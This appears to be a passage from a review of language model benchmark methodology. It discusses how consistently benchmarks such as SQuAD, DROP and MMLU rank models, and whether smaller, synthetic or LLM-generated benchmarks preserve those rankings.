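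Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set, chose the best version using separate validation data, and then tested it. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five examples in the input instead of fine-tuning raised the average only to 0.61.

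The change was especially large for NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which models answer without a passage. Its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

This procedure is close to concurrence. A released model combined with a fixed fine-tuning recipe is a modeling approach in Liu and colleagues' sense, since it produces a different system from each training set. Both studies test whether approaches keep their order across benchmarks when every test is in-domain. Both sets of results suggest that rankings are more consistent when every system is trained for the benchmark it is tested on.

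Zhang and colleagues' models, however, differ in size, architecture and pre-training data at the same time, so the results don't show which modeling choice carries over. The largest has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and none is extractive. The researchers excluded DROP, TriviaQA and others because generating answers takes too much computation. They also excluded Paws-EN because its ranking of the released models ran opposite to those of nearly all the other benchmarks, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. Excluding Paws-EN raises the average agreement before fine-tuning, but the effect on the average after fine-tuning is unknown.

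The gap problem also applies here, because the models range from 70 million parameters to 200 times that many, and large models tend to beat small ones on every benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the average τ after fine-tuning ranged from 0.28 to 0.70. It was lowest for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where two benchmarks would rank about 36 of every 100 pairs of models in opposite orders. The researchers expected a drop, because the models differ mainly in size and amount of pre-training. But people often choose between models of about the same size, and for them a ranking from another benchmark is much less useful than one would expect from the average of 0.76.

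Fine-tuning improved agreement in every size group, so size can't account for the whole effect. The improvement could still be an artifact of the fine-tuning itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted recent text from sources such as Wikipedia. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to reveal differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

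### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, which makes it hard to prepare models for them in this way. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) propose a substitute based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The model first practices on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practices on the test questions without seeing the correct answers, generating 32 responses to each question and earning a reward for those that match the most common answer.

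On GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks, the correlation between the model rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This is a different coefficient from τ, so the numbers aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues'. In a trial with one small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

Practicing on the test questions could inflate a model's scores even if it doesn't see the answers. To check this, Wang and Heckel let models practice on half of another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

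Their method also made some modeling improvements look smaller. In published results, versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the same preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead.

The majority vote can also reward a wrong answer. On a benchmark of medical diagnoses, a model that skipped the first step learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Wang and Heckel add that voting does not suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between responses is a poor sign that they are correct. Their evidence on rankings also comes from only three mathematics benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the method would make rankings agree more closely across tasks as different as those in Zhang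 and colleagues' study.

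## How small or artificial a benchmark can be and still rank methods alike

Large human-written benchmarks, such as SQuAD, are expensive to build. In the first version of their paper, released in 2021, Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether a smaller or program-generated benchmark could have led researchers to the same modeling improvements instead. The 2023 version kept the experiments on this question but shifted the emphasis to agreement among human-written benchmarks.

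Nobody can rerun the history of the field with a different benchmark, so the researchers tested whether a small or artificial benchmark has high concurrence with SQuAD, meaning that it ranks the 20 approaches in a similar order. High concurrence is necessary for a benchmark to have led the field to the same methods. If BERT had scored below the older networks on it, people using that benchmark would have had little reason to adopt BERT. High concurrence isn't sufficient, because a ranking only compares methods that already exist. Researchers also get ideas from studying their systems' mistakes, and mistakes on an artificial benchmark might have suggested different ideas or none.

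### Fewer training questions

The simplest way to make a benchmark cheaper is to collect less data. Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to as few as 1,000 and retrained all 20 approaches on each smaller set, but kept the test questions the same. The table shows τ between each reduced version and full SQuAD, calculated from the EM scores in the paper's appendix.

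| Training questions | All 20 approaches | 10 older networks | 10 pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 40,000 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

When the systems are trained on 20,000 questions, less than a quarter of the original number, only five of the 190 pairs of systems change order and one pair ties. With 1,000 questions, ALBERT-xxlarge falls from 89.1 EM to 76.4 and BiDAF from 67.4 to 8.0, but τ is still 0.77, the same as between full SQuAD and DROP.

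Much of the disagreement comes from one network, QANet. It ranks fourth among the older networks when trained on all of SQuAD but last of all 20 approaches when trained on 10,000 questions, where it accounts for six of the 12 reversed pairs. It apparently needs more data than its competitors. A small training set therefore favors methods that learn from few examples, which aren't always the best methods when data is plentiful. BERT-base has a similar problem with 1,000 questions, scoring 31.8 to FusionNet's 37.5. The other nine pre-trained models still beat every older network.

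### Fill-in-the-blank questions

A program can make cloze questions by masking a word or phrase in existing text, so nobody has to write them. The Children's Book Test (CBT), for example, contains a story in which a lady offers wine to a prince. The question is the next sentence with a word missing: "So to make him lose his head, she drained the ...", and the answer is "cup". Another benchmark, LAMBADA, masks the last word of a passage. CNN and ReCoRD mask names in statements about news stories.

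These benchmarks agree with SQuAD to different degrees. The values of τ again come from the appendix scores.

| Cloze benchmark | All 20 approaches | 10 older networks | 10 pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, named entities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| CBT, common nouns | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| LAMBADA | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| CNN | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ReCoRD | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

CNN needs careful preprocessing, but preprocessing errors do not explain its lower value in the table. The benchmark replaces names with codes such as "@entity3" to stop systems from answering from prior knowledge of the people involved. The original software for DocumentReader, one of the older networks, replaces every word missing from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol. That does little harm on SQuAD, but on CNN it makes many possible answers identical, and the network does no better than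 a trivial baseline. Liu and colleagues kept the codes distinct, which raised DocumentReader's score, and the table uses the corrected results. Even so, the two versions of DocumentReader came last on CNN, although both beat RaSoR and BiDAF on SQuAD.

ReCoRD excludes questions that strong reading-comprehension systems of 2018, which did not use pre-training like BERT's, could already answer. The older networks in Liu and colleagues' study resemble the systems used for this filtering, and they all score between 28.9 and 39.0 on the remaining questions. The filtering probably removed many of the questions that would have separated them. The pre-trained models, which came later, rank much closer to their order on SQuAD.

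### Artificial passages

In bAbI, a set of small reasoning tests, a program generates the passages too. In one passage, Mary goes to the bathroom, John goes to the hallway, and Mary then leaves for the office. The question is where Mary is. Liu and colleagues used the 11 bAbI tasks they could convert to the extractive format, starting with 900 training questions per task.

bAbI could not reproduce SQuAD's ranking, because most scores were either nearly perfect or close to chance. On the task with Mary and John, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100. The other two were versions of SpanBERT, which scored 57 and 61, although the larger one is second on SQuAD. Training on 9,000 questions did not help, since it brought most approaches to 100 on most tasks. On a task about inferring an animal's color from another animal of the same kind, eight of the ten pre-trained models then scored 100, while all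 the older networks scored between 50 and 57. This separates the two generations fairly well but says little about the order within either.

Liu and colleagues then built two artificial benchmarks of their own to find out what a benchmark needs in order to agree with SQuAD. The first, FuzzySyntheticQA, tests one skill: finding the part of a passage whose words resemble those in the question. A program builds each item as follows:

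1. It draws 150 words at random from a vocabulary of 68,429 to form a passage, and picks one of them as the answer.
2. It copies up to ten words from around the answer and masks the answer itself.
3. It replaces some of the copied words with related ones, moves words by up to three places, and drops each word with a probability of 0.2.

The resulting text is nonsense. For example, one passage contains "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship 203 Caesarius madam Deconstruction Guevara", and the question is "Pigs corncrake XXXXX 286 airmanship Kition gracious Modernism Raul". A system can find the answer, "chop", by matching similar words in the question and passage, such as "286" with "203" and "airmanship" with "draftsmanship".

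For the ten older networks, τ between this benchmark and SQuAD is 0.78. This matches the value for QAMR, the human-written benchmark that agrees best with SQuAD, and is far above the 0.42 for Natural Questions. The order of these networks on SQuAD is therefore weak evidence about whether they understand sentences. Much of the progress from one network to the next may have been in fuzzy word matching.

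FuzzySyntheticQA's ranking no longer agrees with SQuAD's once pre-trained models are included. BERT-base scores 4.5 EM on FuzzySyntheticQA and FusionNet scores 64.7, so a researcher who relied on the benchmark in 2018 would have rejected BERT. Four other pre-trained models, including both versions of SpanBERT, score below 1. Over all 20 approaches, τ is about −0.27, which means that more pairs of approaches are in opposite order on the two benchmarks than in the same order.

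Pre-training on real text might be useless for random words, so the researchers tried the same question generator on Wikipedia passages. BERT-base's score rose to 25.5, but τ was still −0.19, so unnatural passages can't be the only cause of the low rank correlation. The scores near zero suggest that training failed outright for some models, in which case their order means very little.

The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, uses facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as two items and a relation between them. To make a passage, a program picks a well-connected item, gathers 50 facts about it and the items linked to it, and joins them without forming grammatical sentences. It chooses at random among the names that Wikidata lists for each item and relation. To make a question, the program masks one part of a fact and rewords the rest. It may use other names, reverse the relation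 (such as from "employer" to "employee") or replace an item with its category.

One passage includes "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The question is "Human XXXXX The River City", and the answer is "birthplace". To match the question to the passage, a system has to connect Jemison with "Human" and Decatur with its nickname, "The River City".

This benchmark ranks methods of both generations much as SQuAD does. τ is 0.86 overall, 0.78 for the older networks and 0.82 for the pre-trained models. The overall figure is slightly higher than τ between SQuAD and Natural Questions (0.84) and clearly higher than between SQuAD and DROP (0.77), even though people wrote Natural Questions and DROP.

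Liu and colleagues hypothesize that WikidataSyntheticQA often requires knowledge about categories and reversed relations, which pre-trained models may be better at using. FuzzySyntheticQA only requires a system to learn which words are similar. The varied names also matter, because when the researchers removed them, every approach scored nearly perfectly, and the benchmark would have had the same problem as bAbI. They did not separately test the role of categories and reversed relations.

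These results show that a benchmark doesn't need natural text to reproduce the SQuAD ranking. They are weaker evidence that someone could have built such a benchmark in 2016, because Liu and colleagues already knew which methods had succeeded when they designed theirs. FuzzySyntheticQA would have looked like an excellent substitute for SQuAD to anyone who tested it on the networks available before BERT. WikidataSyntheticQA could likewise fail to match SQuAD's ranking on a later kind of method.

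### Fewer test questions

Liu and colleagues reduced only the number of training questions and kept the full test set. Having less training data usually makes a system worse. A smaller test set would leave the systems unchanged but make their measured scores less certain, so two systems could swap ranks by chance.

Jia had earlier co-written *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how large an improvement must be for a test set to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant result. SQuAD 2.0, with 8,862 test questions, could detect a gain as small as 0.56 points over the best system of May 2020. WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 items, could detect only gains of 5.26 points or more, but papers that announced a new best score on it reported an average gain of 1.72 points. When a small test set does produce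 a significant result, the measured gain is likely to exaggerate the real one.

Apart from the number of questions, a real gap between two systems is easier to detect when they get mostly the same questions right, because fewer chance differences can hide it. Card and colleagues took this into account when they estimated whether past improvements on GLUE, a collection of language tests, would have been detectable. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons would have met the 80% standard.

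Language models have made short tests more attractive, since running a large model on thousands of questions is slow and expensive. Several methods select a small part of a benchmark, called a micro-benchmark, to stand in for the whole. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how well these subsets preserve the full benchmark's ranking of two models. For each subset, they looked for the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which the subset ranked the better model first at least 80% of the time. They used published results for 366 models on MMLU and for 470 on three other benchmarks.

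Ten randomly chosen MMLU questions could reliably rank two models only if they were at least 20 points apart. tinyBenchmarks, which groups similar questions and picks one from each group, reduced the required gap to 12.5 points. No method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

With about 250 questions, the detectable gap fell to 2 points or less for every selection method, and random selection worked about as well as the others. Random selection is also simpler, because the other methods need results from many models on the full benchmark before they can choose the questions.

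Benchmarks need the most questions when the models being compared are similar. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27% and 40%. In 51% of the pairs, the models were at most 5 points apart, and subsets of 25 questions could not reliably order them. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods of selecting the questions could reliably order only models at least 2 points apart, which left 21% of the pairs in doubt.

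τ alone may not show how large a gap between models a small benchmark can detect. With ten questions chosen by the Anchor Points method, τ with the full benchmark was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but the detectable gap was 6 points on both. Model scores ran from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard, so many pairs were easy to order, while on GPQA they ran only from 21 to 45.

The same reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' 20 approaches, where 29 of the 190 pairs are less than 2 points apart on SQuAD. If a few hundred questions are about as informative on SQuAD as on MMLU-Pro, a test of that size would leave the order of many of these pairs uncertain. The gap between the two generations of approaches could still keep τ high.

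Carefully selected tests may also need replacing as models change. Yauney and colleagues mostly split their models at random into one group for choosing questions and another for testing the choice, so both groups contained similar kinds of models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, which selects a few benchmarks to predict scores on the others, recommends selecting again whenever the set of models and benchmarks changes.

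### Questions written by language models

Language models can now write fluent passages and questions, so a generated benchmark can look much more like SQuAD than FuzzySyntheticQA does. But questions that look realistic may still be too easy, or may rank methods differently than SQuAD does.

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) examines both problems. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset about negation. Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then judged whether questions followed the original guidelines, without being told which ones the model had written. They accepted 81.2% of the generated DROP questions and 78.1% of the human-written ones. For CondaQA, the figures were 64.5% and 58.1%.

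The generated questions were nevertheless easier. The table shows how five language models scored on questions that had passed further checks.

| Model | DROP, original (F1) | DROP, generated (F1) | CondaQA, original (accuracy) | CondaQA, generated (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
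| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

On DROP, every model gained at least 16 points and the ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, six of the ten pairs of models changed order, and GPT-4o went from last place to first. The researchers conclude that generated benchmarks cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

The evidence that the ranking changed is weaker than the evidence that the questions were easier. The researchers collected 1,242 answers, three per question, so the two generated datasets together had at most about 414 questions, including edited versions. On generated CondaQA, the five models are within 8 points of each other, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and a current one might write harder questions.

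YourBench, a tool that uses language models to write questions from documents, produced more encouraging results in 2025. Its developers generated questions to imitate MMLU-Pro and tested 86 models on them, for less than $15 per model. The Pearson correlations with the original results were between 0.91 and 0.99. However, the models ranged from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether generated questions can rank models of similar ability.

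*BenchBench* (2026) compares test suites written by different language models and finds that agreement with a reference ranking varies sharply between settings. In some settings the ranking is stable whichever model writes the questions, while in others it is more sensitive to ambiguous questions and to questions that barely separate the models. Testing a model on questions written by a model from the same family also has a measurable but usually modest effect.
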